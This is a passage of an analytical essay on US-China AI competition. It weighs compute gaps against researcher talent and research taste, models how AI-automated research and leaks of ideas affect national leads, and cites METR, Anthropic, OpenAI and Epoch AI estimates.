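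Combined with the earlier table, that assumption implies that with equal headcounts, Chinese researchers would need 1.9 times the average taste of American researchers to offset a fivefold compute gap. If taste varies as much within each country's laboratories as it does in the model, the median Chinese researcher would have to match an American at about the 94th percentile. For a twofold gap, Chinese researchers would need only 1.3 times the average taste, and the median Chinese researcher would have to match an American at about the 74th percentile.

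Neither is impossible, but the fivefold case would require an extraordinary difference between the two workforces. Public evidence suggests that the two countries' best researchers are more evenly matched than that.

Taste and compute are also less independent than the multiplication implies. Researchers develop taste by running experiments, and it becomes outdated as methods change. A laboratory with few chips gives its staff less practice, particularly with the largest models. On the other hand, averaging everyone's taste probably understates the influence of the few people who set a laboratory's direction. China might need only a few dozen people with exceptional taste, rather than thousands, if those few could choose the experiments for everyone else.

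The poll of eight people is weak evidence for any exact number, and researchers may overrate the importance of talent like their own. Still, a low σ for headcount doesn't rule out a large gain from better judgement.

### What laboratories' budgets show

The AI Futures Project also relied on OpenAI spending six times as much on compute as on labour. The ratio is much lower if only research compute is counted. The Information reported that in 2024 OpenAI spent about $1 billion on research compute and $700 million on salaries, a ratio of 1.4 to one. If salaries make up 40% of total pay, as Whitfill and Wu assume, OpenAI's staff cost about $1.75 billion, more than its research compute. Both labour figures include employees who aren't researchers, so they overstate the cost of research labour.

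Even an accurate ratio would be hard to interpret. It reflects the value of each input to research only if companies can buy as much of either as they want at the going price. They can't do that with outstanding researchers, because there are very few. A laboratory that wants to hire ten more but can find only one may spend the rest of the money on chips.

The trend in spending may count against the AI Futures Project's conclusion. When σ is below 1, an input that gets cheaper takes a shrinking share of the budget, because the company can't make much use of more of it. Compute has got much cheaper, yet laboratories have spent a growing share of their budgets on it, and Whitfill and Wu's estimate of 2.58 for σ reflects this pattern. The growing share could mean that chips and people replace each other easily, or that larger models have made each experiment more expensive.

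*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* uses a formula with σ equal to 1 and gives compute a weight of about two thirds. Under this formula, a Chinese laboratory with four times its rival's staff would have 54% of the rival's research effort if it had a fifth of the compute, and would match the rival if it had half. The weights differ from those implied by Kokotajlo and Lifland's guesses, but the result is nearly the same for a twofold compute gap and less favorable to China for a fivefold gap.

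### Gains that appear only at large scale

All these calculations treat an algorithmic improvement as worth the same to every laboratory that has it. Some improvements are worth more to a laboratory with more compute, and that could put a smaller laboratory at a further disadvantage.

For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained small language models with and without various innovations and measured how much compute each saved. Most saved a similar proportion at every model size tested, and together these reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten. The important exception was the switch to the Transformer from the LSTM, an older design that processes text one word at a time. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. At the compute typical of notable models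 in 2023, the extrapolated saving was 352-fold.

A better rule for dividing compute between a bigger model and more training text also became more valuable with scale. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88% of the efficiency gains that Gundlach and colleagues reconstruct. They conclude that algorithmic progress has benefited developers with large budgets much more than those with small ones.

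The effect is probably milder for China than that suggests. By the study's figures, the advantage over LSTMs grows by 63% a year, while the compute used to train notable models grows about fourfold. This implies that a laboratory with a fifth of the compute gains about 1.7 times less from switching away from LSTMs. That is a real loss, but the very large differences are between frontier companies and people training tiny models, and China's leading laboratories are much closer to the frontier companies. The 352-fold figure is also uncertain because it is extrapolated from models with fewer than 30 million parameters to training budgets many thousands of times larger. The study covers innovations only up to 2023, so it leaves out reasoning models.

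Finding such methods may be a harder problem for a smaller laboratory. An idea that does little for a small model, or even makes it worse, could be very valuable in a large one. Josephson argues in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the improvements that matter most at scale also take the most compute to find and validate. If he is right, research taste helps less than it seems to, because even a very good researcher needs large experiments to tell which promising ideas will work.

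The strongest evidence on the other side comes from *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025), which catalogued 36 innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated how much compute their inventors had used. Researchers limited to eight H100 chips could still have developed about half. A quarter needed almost no computation because they were more efficient ways of doing the same mathematics, though testing them could still take many chips at once. Barnett concluded that American export controls were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries.

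His catalogue includes the Transformer, whose inventors trained all their models on one machine with eight chips of a much older type. So the innovation that gained most from scale in Gundlach and colleagues' study didn't take much compute to invent. Other researchers needed far more compute to learn how much better it would become in larger models.

Barnett counted only the experiments that appeared in published papers. He left out failed ideas, unpublished preliminary work, most of the later tests at larger scale, and anything that closed laboratories kept secret. The compute used to develop a typical innovation was also more than doubling each year, and he projected that by 2028 the median innovation would need about 1,000 H100s. Any leading Chinese company could easily supply that for one experiment. It would have difficulty running hundreds of them, most of which fail, and then confirming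 the best ideas in frontier-size models.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) suggests four possible ways round that difficulty: better extrapolation from small experiments, more efficient experiments, research directions that need less compute, and progress that needs no experiments. All four rely on researchers' skill. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* adds that most software progress may come from better data rather than new algorithms. If so, skill at choosing and cleaning data might save more compute than skill at inventing new algorithms, but a laboratory can also get good data by distilling a rival's model.

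The laboratories could produce better evidence. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how they divide research spending between people, data and different uses of compute. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposes giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much each team achieves. A company that did this with a few dozen teams would learn more about σ than we have learned from all the polls so far.

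## What is human skill worth once AIs do much of the research?

The trade-off between chips and researchers changes once chips can run AI researchers. American laboratories already use AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks such as writing a program, running an experiment with it and fixing what goes wrong. If agents come to do everything a researcher does, the country with more chips will also have more researchers. If some essential work still needs people, progress can't go much faster than those people work, and a more skilled human staff could be worth more than before.

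### If AIs can do the whole job

Whitfill and Wu describe the extreme case, in which an AI replaces a human researcher perfectly. A laboratory's research labour is then:

L = H + AK/c

H is the human staff, K is the compute for running AIs, A is the quality of the laboratory's algorithms, and c is the compute that one AI researcher would need if A were 1. The laboratory can therefore run AK/c AI researchers.

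Suppose China has three units of human research labour and the United States has one, but the United States has five times as much compute for running AIs. China's three units could mean three times as many researchers or researchers who are three times as productive, since both have the same effect in the formula.

| AI researchers, US and China | Total US labour | Total Chinese labour |
|---|---|---|
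| None | 1 | 3 |
| 10 and 2 | 11 | 5 |
| 100 and 20 | 101 | 23 |
| 1,000 and 200 | 1,001 | 203 |

China's lead disappears as soon as a significant number of AIs join the research, and the ratio then moves towards the fivefold compute gap. In the last row, China would have 201 units even without its human advantage. Anthropic has described a similar future, in which AIs design their own successors and, as The Decoder reports, only compute limits the pace.

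Human skill can still matter through A. If Chinese engineers halved the compute needed to run an AI researcher, China could run twice as many AI researchers with the same compute. DeepSeek's memory-saving attention was a step of this kind. But to cancel the compute gap in this example, China would need a fivefold advantage that American laboratories couldn't copy.

### If some work still needs people

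Karthik Tadepalli of GovAI, an AI governance research group, models the other case in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. He treats AI research as a large set of tasks, all of them necessary. AIs can do a share α of the tasks, and only people can do the rest. L is human labour. X is effective compute for running AIs, measured as the number of human researchers it can match on the automated tasks.

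If α is below X/(L + X), people work only on the tasks that AIs can't do, and research effort is:

R = [α^(1/σ) X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − α)^(1/σ) L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

If α is above that threshold, the AIs are spread so thinly that people help with the automated tasks too. Research effort is then L + X, as in the full-replacement case.

Here σ measures how easily extra work on one research task makes up for too little work on another, whereas most of the earlier estimates concerned people and experiment compute. Tadepalli uses 0.61, from an economic model of AI automation by Epoch AI. At any value below 1, even unlimited AI labour can't raise research effort above a ceiling of L/(1 − α)^(1/(1−σ)), where L is human labour and α is the share of tasks automated. With half the tasks automated, the ceiling is 5.9 times the human labour, so a country with three times the human labour has three times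 the ceiling.

The table applies his formula to the same two countries. The inputs are illustrative, and both countries have the same α.

| Share of tasks AIs can do | AI labour (X), US and China | US research effort | Chinese research effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 1 | 3 |
| 30% | 10 and 2 | 2.3 | 4.8 |
| 50% | 10 and 2 | 4.3 | 5 |
| 75% | 10 and 2 | 9 | 5 |
| 95% | 100 and 20 | 91 | 23 |

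When half the tasks are automated, China is slightly ahead with a fifth of the compute. The American laboratory puts ten times as much work into each automated task as into each human one, so most of its extra AI labour is wasted. China has enough people to do the human tasks and still help the AIs with theirs.

If AI labour stays at 10 units in the United States and 2 in China, that lead disappears once AIs can do about 55% of the tasks. At 95%, with ten times as much AI labour in both countries, the American ceiling is more than 2,000, which is too high to matter much. China's 23 is the sum of its three units of people and 20 units of AI labour.

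By the same formula, making the American staff 10% more productive raises American research effort by 8% when AIs can do half the tasks, but by only about 1% when they can do 95%. For China the gains are 6% and 1%. In absolute terms, though, a good researcher adds more in the country with more chips, and the gap widens with automation. A researcher who would add 0.1 units in China would add 0.34 in America at 50% automation and 1.1 at 95%. Automation would therefore give American laboratories a stronger reason to outbid Chinese ones for the best people, including those trained in China.

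These results depend on σ, which nobody has measured well. Tadepalli considers values from 0 to 0.83. If σ is 0.83, the United States already leads 5.5 to 5 at 50% automation. If σ is 0, so that no amount of work on one task makes up for too little on another, China leads 5 to 2 at 50% automation and still leads 23 to 20 at 95%. But China keeps its lead at 95% only if σ is below about 0.05, which would mean that the most neglected task almost entirely determines the pace of research.

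The model also leaves out the compute needed for experiments. Its chips only run AI researchers, so neither country has to wait for an experiment to finish. Including experiments would probably hurt China more than America, since China has fewer chips.

### How long would people remain the limit?

Tadepalli uses measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, to estimate how quickly AIs take over the remaining tasks. METR's "time horizon" is the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Tadepalli assumes that AIs can do every research task shorter than their horizon and none that is longer. Given how METR's tasks vary in length, each doubling of the horizon would then automate about 60% of the remaining human work.

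METR found that the horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023. At that pace, AIs would go from doing half of research tasks to doing 95% in about 11 months. The figure of 60% is uncertain, and at the low end of Tadepalli's range of task lengths, the change would take more than two years. Either way, China would have only a short time to benefit from a larger human staff.

Assuming that both countries have the same α makes little difference in this example. Chinese models lag by seven months on average, according to Epoch AI, which is about 1.6 doublings of the horizon. On these numbers, Chinese AIs could do about 78% of the tasks when American AIs could do 95%. China's research effort would fall only from 23 to 22, because it is short of AI labour rather than of tasks to give it. The lag would matter more if Chinese AIs were also less productive at the tasks they could do.

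By his central estimates, doubling cumulative research effort cuts the share of tasks only humans can do by a factor of 2.5 and makes AIs 2.1 times as efficient to run. The supply of AI labour is the tighter limit in 80% of his simulations, and 49% of them end in a self-sustaining acceleration. If he is right, the most useful human skill may be getting more AI labour out of each chip, and Chinese engineers have had a lot of practice doing that.

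The weak point in this method is the assumption that longer tasks are harder. A senior researcher might choose between two research programmes in an afternoon, and an AI that can write code for a week may still choose badly. METR's tasks also have known answers, unlike many research problems. The measurements are becoming less dependable too, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in the title of their paper, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*.

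### How much research AIs did in 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. Tadepalli explains that Anthropic got this figure by sorting the work into 378 categories, weighting each by the staff time spent on it, and rating how far AIs had automated it.

Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings and published only the totals, so outsiders can't check them. People also supervise the work that Claude leads. Weighting by staff time also gives very little weight to a decision that takes an hour but determines what the laboratory does for a month.

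OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day worked by a person in its research organisation. Before June, the agents had worked fewer hours than the people.

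The agents still need help. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. The next goal is to build an automated researcher by March 2028. According to Fortune (2026), it would set its own research questions and need less supervision.

If AIs can do 26% of research tasks and supply 3.1 units of labour for each human unit, Tadepalli's formula gives 1.9 times the research effort of the people alone. Unlimited AI labour would raise that only to 2.2 times. Making the staff 10% more productive would still raise research effort by about 9%. This rough estimate combines figures from two companies and treats an hour of an agent's work as equal to an hour of a person's, so the exact numbers are unreliable. But if they are roughly right, human skill was still worth almost as much in mid-2026 as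 before agents arrived.

The best outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's researchers spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff, but Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. The main result, as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

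The match with the 1.9 from Tadepalli's formula is partly luck, because benchmark scores don't measure research effort. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other laboratories' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

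METR's interviews help to show which of the two models fits better. Staff said that AIs were speeding up research mainly by assisting people and had so far made few fully autonomous contributions, according to passages the blogger thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR's view in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), writing that AI "can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own" but that the pace could increase further.

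So laboratories were still much closer to the case where people limit progress than to the case where AIs fully replace them, but that may change soon. METR saw no sign that algorithms, compute or data would hold Anthropic back over the next 12 months, though it had changed its mind about these limits several times. Benjamin Todd extrapolates that Claude will lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and plausibly do nearly all of it by the end of that year. But the trend he extrapolates began only in February 2026, and the last tasks may be much harder to automate than the early ones.

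Employees' estimates are much higher than METR's. The Indian Express reports that in informal polls, Anthropic staff using the company's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. If that were accurate, something else would have to explain why models improved only twice as fast. But METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and METR's past research found that people answer such questions poorly.

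In METR's *Uplift is insensitive to σ, assuming ~8× code output*, METR researcher Thomas Kwa gets a lower figure from the amount of code that Anthropic produces. If researchers used to spend half their time on code and now produce eight times as much of it, their overall productivity is about 2.8 times what it was (the square root of eight). The result barely changes with how well code substitutes for other work. Kwa says this is his own opinion and that others at METR disagree. One reader said they could test more product ideas than before but found good ones about as often, which suggests that producing code faster doesn't improve people's choice of what to build.

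### The same staff with a weaker model

These figures come from two American companies and may not describe Chinese ones. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the evidence depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" from companies. Without similar accounts from DeepSeek or Alibaba, outsiders have to work out China's position from its models and chips.

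METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gives an idea of how much a lag in AI models slows research. Participants had eight hours of working time to make a program that fine-tunes a model run faster. METR randomly gave each of them one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or Fable 5, which came out about four months apart. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times.

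If this held for research in general, a Chinese laboratory whose models were four months behind would need nearly twice the staff to keep up. That would cancel most of a twofold advantage in staff and cut a fourfold one to about twofold. Chinese researchers could avoid some of the loss by getting around the restrictions on using American models, as some have allegedly done to collect answers for distillation.

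The experiment was a pilot, and METR describes such notes as unpolished. Making a program faster also suits AIs, because anyone can measure the result. A better model may help much less with deciding which program is worth writing. Still, most comparisons of Chinese and American talent leave this effect out, and it will grow if the gap between successive models grows.

### Which skills last longest

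AIs are taking over junior work first. The Information's *Nvidia’s New Hedge Against Chip Competitors?* reports that Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, would choose the company's GPT-5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks. This weakens China's advantage in numbers, which is largest among students. Thousands of extra graduates add little to a country's research if its laboratories can run agents instead, though some will become the senior researchers it needs later.

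People still do most of the work of setting research directions. OpenAI sorted its agents' output by type of work, using categories proposed by Epoch AI. Output grew in every category between January and August 2026, but high-level planning remained a very small part of the total. That small share is limited evidence that people do the planning, since a plan takes far fewer words than the code that carries it out. But OpenAI also says that people set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up a system.

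A large staff helps little with this kind of work. Tadepalli criticises older models of research for implying that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. His own formula has a similar problem with human labour, because it counts three ordinary researchers the same as one who is three times as good. If the last task left to humans is choosing research directions, China's three units are worth what the table shows only if they represent better judgement. The evidence suggests that neither country has a clear lead in top researchers.

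More people may be needed to judge results for a while. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that as Claude wrote more code, human review became the bottleneck at Anthropic. A country with many competent engineers could ease that bottleneck by adding reviewers. This advantage would last only until AIs could reliably check each other's work, and checking code is probably easier to automate than deciding whether an experiment shows what it seems to show.

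Directing agents is a newer skill. Researchers have to split a project into suitable tasks, notice when an agent has gone wrong and decide which lines of work to stop. They learn this mostly through practice, which uses compute. By mid-August the median OpenAI researcher, ranked by usage, used more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices outside customers pay, and the top tenth each used more than $7,000 worth. Chinese laboratories have less compute to give their staff, although their models are often much cheaper to run. Their researchers may get plenty of practice with weaker agents but little with the best ones.

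### Can researchers pass their taste to AIs?

A skill advantage might last after AIs take over much of the research if those AIs learned from the skilled researchers. One way to teach research taste would be to have excellent researchers rank proposed experiments, train a model to predict their rankings, and reward a second model for proposals that the first rates highly. Laboratories could also train models on records of daily work, which include examples of human judgement such as a researcher stopping an agent and redirecting it.

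This would suit a country with a few outstanding people, because a laboratory can copy a trained model as often as its chips allow. A researcher who could once guide 20 colleagues might influence thousands of AI researchers. In Tadepalli's model, an AI that does a task better counts as more AI labour from the same chips. If AIs can do 95% of the tasks, tripling China's human staff again would raise its research effort from 23 to 29, whereas doubling what each of its AIs achieves would raise it to 43.

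China would still be behind America's 91 in that example. To catch up, its AIs would have to achieve about 4.5 times as much with the same compute, and American researchers would be teaching their own AIs too.

It is also unclear how much research taste AIs can learn from human experts. A model trained on experts' rankings may learn what impresses them, including their shared mistakes. It would do better if it could also learn from experimental results, but that takes many experiments, and a laboratory with more chips can run more of them. Taste also goes out of date as methods change, so the AIs would need to keep learning. After a while they would learn mainly from experiments that AIs had chosen, and the original human advantage would matter less and less.

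A Chinese advantage in research taste may also be harder to keep once that taste is inside a model. An American company has to hire a Chinese researcher to get their judgement, but it can download an open-weight Chinese model for free. Even if the weights are private, a rival could train its own model on the Chinese model's assessments of thousands of research proposals. If research taste passes between models as easily as R1's mathematical ability did, teaching it to AIs would preserve the skill but might soon give it to both countries.

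## Does a lead grow or shrink when progress compounds?

A country's lead in AI can be measured in months or in capability, and one can shrink while the other grows. Suppose American software doubles in efficiency every six months and China is six months behind, so American software is twice as efficient as China's. Research then speeds up tenfold, and software efficiency doubles about every 18 days. Even if China cuts its lag to one month, American software is now 3.2 times as efficient as China's.

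Whether the gap in capability or the lag in months matters more depends on what the lead is for. A country that wants to use its AIs against a rival needs a large gap in capability while the contest lasts. If software eventually levels off, the follower reaches the same level as the leader, only a few months later.

### Better AIs, harder problems

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses a toy example to show when progress would accelerate. A fixed stock of chips runs one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can then run two AI researchers.

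If every doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If every doubling takes only one and a half times as many, they take 2, 1.5 and 1.125 months. If that pattern continued without limit, progress would become infinite after eight months, which can't happen. The two cases show how sharply the outcome changes with the difficulty of finding new ideas.

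A second country with a fifth of the chips would take five times as long for each doubling. In the accelerating case, its first doubling would take ten months, and the leader would reach the eight-month mark before then.

Economists describe the same contest with an equation that Charles Jones proposed in 1995 and that Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* applies to software. If AIs do all the research, it becomes:

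dA/dt = cK^λ A^(1−β+λ)

A is software efficiency, measured as the amount of research the AIs do per unit of compute, and dA/dt is the rate at which it improves. K is the compute that runs the AI researchers, so total research effort is K times A. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much faster progress gets when effort increases. It is usually below 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. With λ at 0.5, four times the effort doubles the pace. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as software improves. The constant c covers everything else that makes research productive, including skill.

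Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of software, cK^λ A^(λ−β). The returns to research, r, equal λ/β. Each improvement makes the next one come faster if r is above 1 and more slowly if r is below 1. If r is exactly 1, growth stays steady.

### A head start or a lasting advantage

Human skill can enter this equation in two ways. Chinese researchers might build better software before AIs take over the research, which would give China a higher A at the start but no further help. They might instead pass their research taste on to their AIs, which would give China a higher c, so it would keep getting more progress from the same effort.

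Take the head start first, with America having five times the compute. If China's software were five times as efficient, it could run as many AI researchers as America. It would still fall behind, because it would already have used up the easier ideas and its next doubling would take more work. China keeps pace only if the two growth rates are equal, and for r above 1 this requires a head start of:

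5^(r/(r−1))

If r is 2, that is a factor of 25. China would then have five times as many AI researchers as America, and its next doubling would take five times as much work.

A lasting advantage can be much smaller. Whatever the value of r, China's c would have to be 5^λ times America's, or about 2.2 times if λ is 0.5. China would then make 2.2 times as much progress from the same research effort. Because some work is duplicated, this is equivalent to every Chinese AI researcher doing five times as much.

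| What China would need to keep pace | Twofold compute gap | Fivefold gap | Sevenfold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head start in software, r = 3 | 2.8 times | 11 times | 19 times |
| Head start in software, r = 2 | 4 times | 25 times | 49 times |
| Head start in software, r = 1.2 | 64 times | 15,625 times | 118,000 times |
| Lasting advantage in research productivity, any r, λ = 0.5 | 1.4 times | 2.2 times | 2.6 times |

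Davidson and Houlden (2025) assume in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* that software, measured by its value to AI research, has recently doubled every three months. At that pace, a 25-fold head start is 14 months of progress, and a 15,625-fold one is about three and a half years. China's best models are now several months behind, though part of that lag comes from having fewer chips. If China pooled its compute, it might face a roughly twofold gap, and at r = 2 a six-month head start would be enough to offset that gap.

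A smaller head start would still put China ahead for a while. Suppose r is 2, λ is 0.5, the compute gap is fivefold and China's software starts out five times as efficient. If the efficiency of American software initially doubles every month, America overtakes China after about three and a half months, so China would have to do something important with its lead before then.

When r is below 1, a head start fades completely and compute sets the long-run ratio of American to Chinese software efficiency. With r at 0.5, American software would end up five times as efficient as China's however far ahead China began, and America would have 25 times as many AI researchers. A lasting Chinese skill advantage of 5^λ would still bring China's software level with America's.

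These figures illustrate the standard model, which nobody has fitted to China and America. They assume that the two countries learn nothing from each other, that neither gets more chips, and that software can improve forever. They also assume that research takes only thinking. Epoch AI warns that this last assumption makes self-sustaining acceleration look too likely if experiments keep needing a lot of compute.

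It also makes a head start look too useful. Davidson and Houlden treat experiment compute as a separate input that counts as much as the AIs' labour. With their central values, the head start China would need against a fivefold compute gap rises from 15,625 times to about 240 million times, while the lasting advantage it would need hardly changes, at 2.6 times. The required head start is so large because better software lets a country run more AI researchers but, in this version of the model, doesn't give them more experiments.

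Whitfill and Wu show that the outcome also depends on σ for compute and researchers. If σ is below 1, the ceiling on research effort applies to AI researchers too, and progress could accelerate without limit only if software improvements made further ones easier to find. If they did, a constant human staff would be enough to set off an explosion, which has not happened. So with σ below 1, China's head start would almost certainly fade even if r were well above 1.

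### How high are the returns to research?

The best data on r come from chess. Developers of Stockfish, a free chess program, record how much stronger each change makes it and how many tests they run. From these records, Epoch AI estimated r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so a value slightly above 1 is possible.

Epoch AI also estimated r in four other fields, measuring research effort by the number of people publishing in each. Forethought reports central estimates of 1.1 for linear programming, 1.4 for image recognition, 1.6 for reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Each estimate relies on a single average rate of progress, and Epoch AI couldn't rule out values below 1 for any of them. Two of them also measure the efficiency of training or of data use, rather than the efficiency of running AIs, which is the quantity used in the model.

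Extrapolating from these fields to AI that improves itself takes a lot of judgement. Davidson and Houlden start from the 1.4 for image recognition and double it to 2.8, because a more efficient training method also produces a more capable model. They then raise it to 4 to include improvements made after the main training run, such as better prompting and fine-tuning.

They then lower the estimate in three steps. In their scenario the stock of chips is fixed, so researchers can't run ever more experiments as they do now, which lowers the estimate to 3. Researchers also can't look for easy improvements at hardware scales nobody has tried, which lowers it to 1.7. Finally, they lower it to 1.2 because they expect returns to get worse as software improves.

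The final estimate is close to the initial one, but only because several large guesses happen to cancel out. The range runs from 0.4 to 3.6. At the top of that range, a ninefold head start would offset a fivefold compute gap, but at values of 1 or below, no head start would.

Newer estimates don't narrow the range much. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* cites work by Ho and Whitfill that puts r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. If r stayed that high and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of AI progress would increase tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* argues that accounting for compute bottlenecks cuts the effective returns to about a third, which puts them below 1.

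Most of the central estimates are between 1 and 2. In that range self-sustaining acceleration is possible, but a country with much less compute would need an enormous head start to benefit from it. Even at 1.9, China would need software 30 times as efficient as America's to offset a fivefold compute gap. So a talent advantage that ends once AIs take over the research is unlikely to be enough, and the case for China depends on a lasting one.

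### What would end the acceleration?

No amount of research will make a pocket calculator match a top scientist, so r must eventually fall to zero. Davidson and Houlden guess that the first AIs able to do all AI research will be 6 to 16 factors of ten below the limits of software efficiency.

They reach this result by comparing AI with human learning. They assume that training such an AI takes about 10,000 times as much computation as a brain does in 30 years. They then add possible gains over human learning, such as better teaching material and learning methods that a brain can't physically use. They call the result a "massive remaining uncertainty".

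In their model, r falls by the same amount with every doubling and reaches zero at the limit. With their median values, r drops below 1 after about seven doublings, a 160-fold improvement. Research becomes eight times as fast when AIs take over, so those doublings take only two and a half months. By the end of them, progress is about 15% faster than it was just after that jump. Almost all of the speedup therefore comes from the initial jump rather than compounding.

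A follower four to eight months behind would reach full automation after the leader's progress had stopped accelerating. It could still be far behind in capability, because the leader would have had months of very fast progress. Across all their simulations, Davidson and Houlden find about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress happens within one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years does.

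If both countries approach the same limit on software efficiency, their software would end up equally efficient, regardless of which had a head start or greater research productivity. America would still have five times as much compute, so it could run five times as many copies of equally good AIs. A skill advantage would therefore have to produce its benefits before software levelled off.

Other obstacles could end the acceleration earlier. Training a new model can take three months or more, which is longer than the whole accelerating phase at Davidson and Houlden's median values. But when they let laboratories in their model use some efficiency gains to shorten training runs, the results barely changed. Data may be a harder obstacle, since AIs can quickly check whether a program runs faster but can't learn biology without slow experiments. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers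 an intelligence explosion?*, AI assistance had not yet raised research productivity enough to start a self-sustaining acceleration as of September 2026.

### When ideas leak

The calculations so far leave out the ideas that leak between the two countries.

Kokotajlo changed his mind about leads because he had made a mistake on this point. In 2019 he had argued that one project could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", enough to take over the world, even in a "soft takeoff", in which AI transforms the world as the Industrial Revolution did, but 10 to 100 times as fast. He thought a lead of four months to three years might be enough if the project could keep it for a few years, which he considered reasonably likely.

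*Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* withdraws the argument because it confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose a project has 100 ideas that its rivals lack, and the rivals discover 100 ideas a year, so the project is a year ahead. If the rivals start discovering 1,000 ideas a year, the same 100 ideas put the project only about five weeks ahead, and it would need 1,000 secret ideas to keep its one-year lead.

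Kokotajlo imagined two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart, representing two projects that keep all their ideas secret. The distance between the cars grows, but the second stays three seconds behind. He then supposed that 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public discoveries, which act like a strong wind pushing both cars. In that case, the leader's distance ahead grows slightly, but its lead in seconds shrinks sharply.

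One reader asked whether the ability to dominate depends on the lead in ideas rather than the lead in time. Kokotajlo answered "Maybe". If so, the correction damages Kokotajlo's original argument less than he thought. Another reader suggested that leaks and spying might speed up less than research, which would make secrets easier to keep. Kokotajlo agreed that this would help the leader but wasn't sure it would be enough.

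The size of China's lag depends heavily on how fast leaks close the gap. Suppose r is 1, λ is 0.5 and America has five times the compute. Without leaks, China would improve its software at 45% of the American pace. If leaks close half of the gap, counted in doublings, every six months, China's lag settles at just under five months. If software efficiency doubles every three months, American software is then about three times as efficient as China's.

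| Pace of research | Speed of leaks | China's lag | American software advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent pace | Closes half the gap in six months | about 5 months | 3 times |
| Ten times faster | Unchanged | about 5 months | more than 60,000 times |
| Ten times faster | Ten times faster | about 2 weeks | 3 times |

The 60,000-fold gap would take many months to develop, and software might reach its limits first. But the table shows why China's success at staying close today doesn't guarantee the same during an acceleration. People now carry many of the ideas between laboratories, and they won't do it ten times as fast. AIs might spread ideas that quickly if China's were good enough to work out how American products were built.

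The follower can also take a shortcut by getting hold of the leader's latest model. Suppose an American company uses one model to build a second and the second to build a third. A Chinese company that gets the third can start work on a fourth without paying for the research behind the earlier ones. This is a serious objection to Amodei's claim that America could make its lead last by using AI to build better AI.

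The American company could keep its best models for internal use and sell weaker ones, though it would lose some revenue. That would limit distillation but wouldn't stop a spy from stealing the weights. Even if China stole the model, it would have fewer chips to run it on, so America could still build the fourth model first.

Leaks would also work against a Chinese skill advantage. To run as many AI researchers as America, China would have to keep its software five times as efficient as America's. In the example with r at 1 and no leaks, China would eventually achieve this if its research productivity stayed more than 2.2 times America's. If leaks close half the gap every six months and American software doubles in efficiency every three months, China's research productivity would have to be about four times America's.

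Chips don't leak the way ideas do. Both countries have an American algorithm once it reaches China, but when a chip is smuggled into China, nobody else can use it, and the next one costs just as much to make. If all ideas spread immediately, the two countries would have equally good software and America would still have five times the computing power. Leaks therefore reduce the software lead America gets from its chips, but they could eliminate a Chinese lead that consisted of better ideas.

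### From better AI to a richer economy

A country could also lose its lead in AI models and still pull ahead economically. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, models a leader and a follower, which could be two countries or two groups of allies. It tracks the gaps between them in how good their AI is, how widely they use it, and how much hardware they have. Each gap can widen the others, while the spread of technology narrows them.

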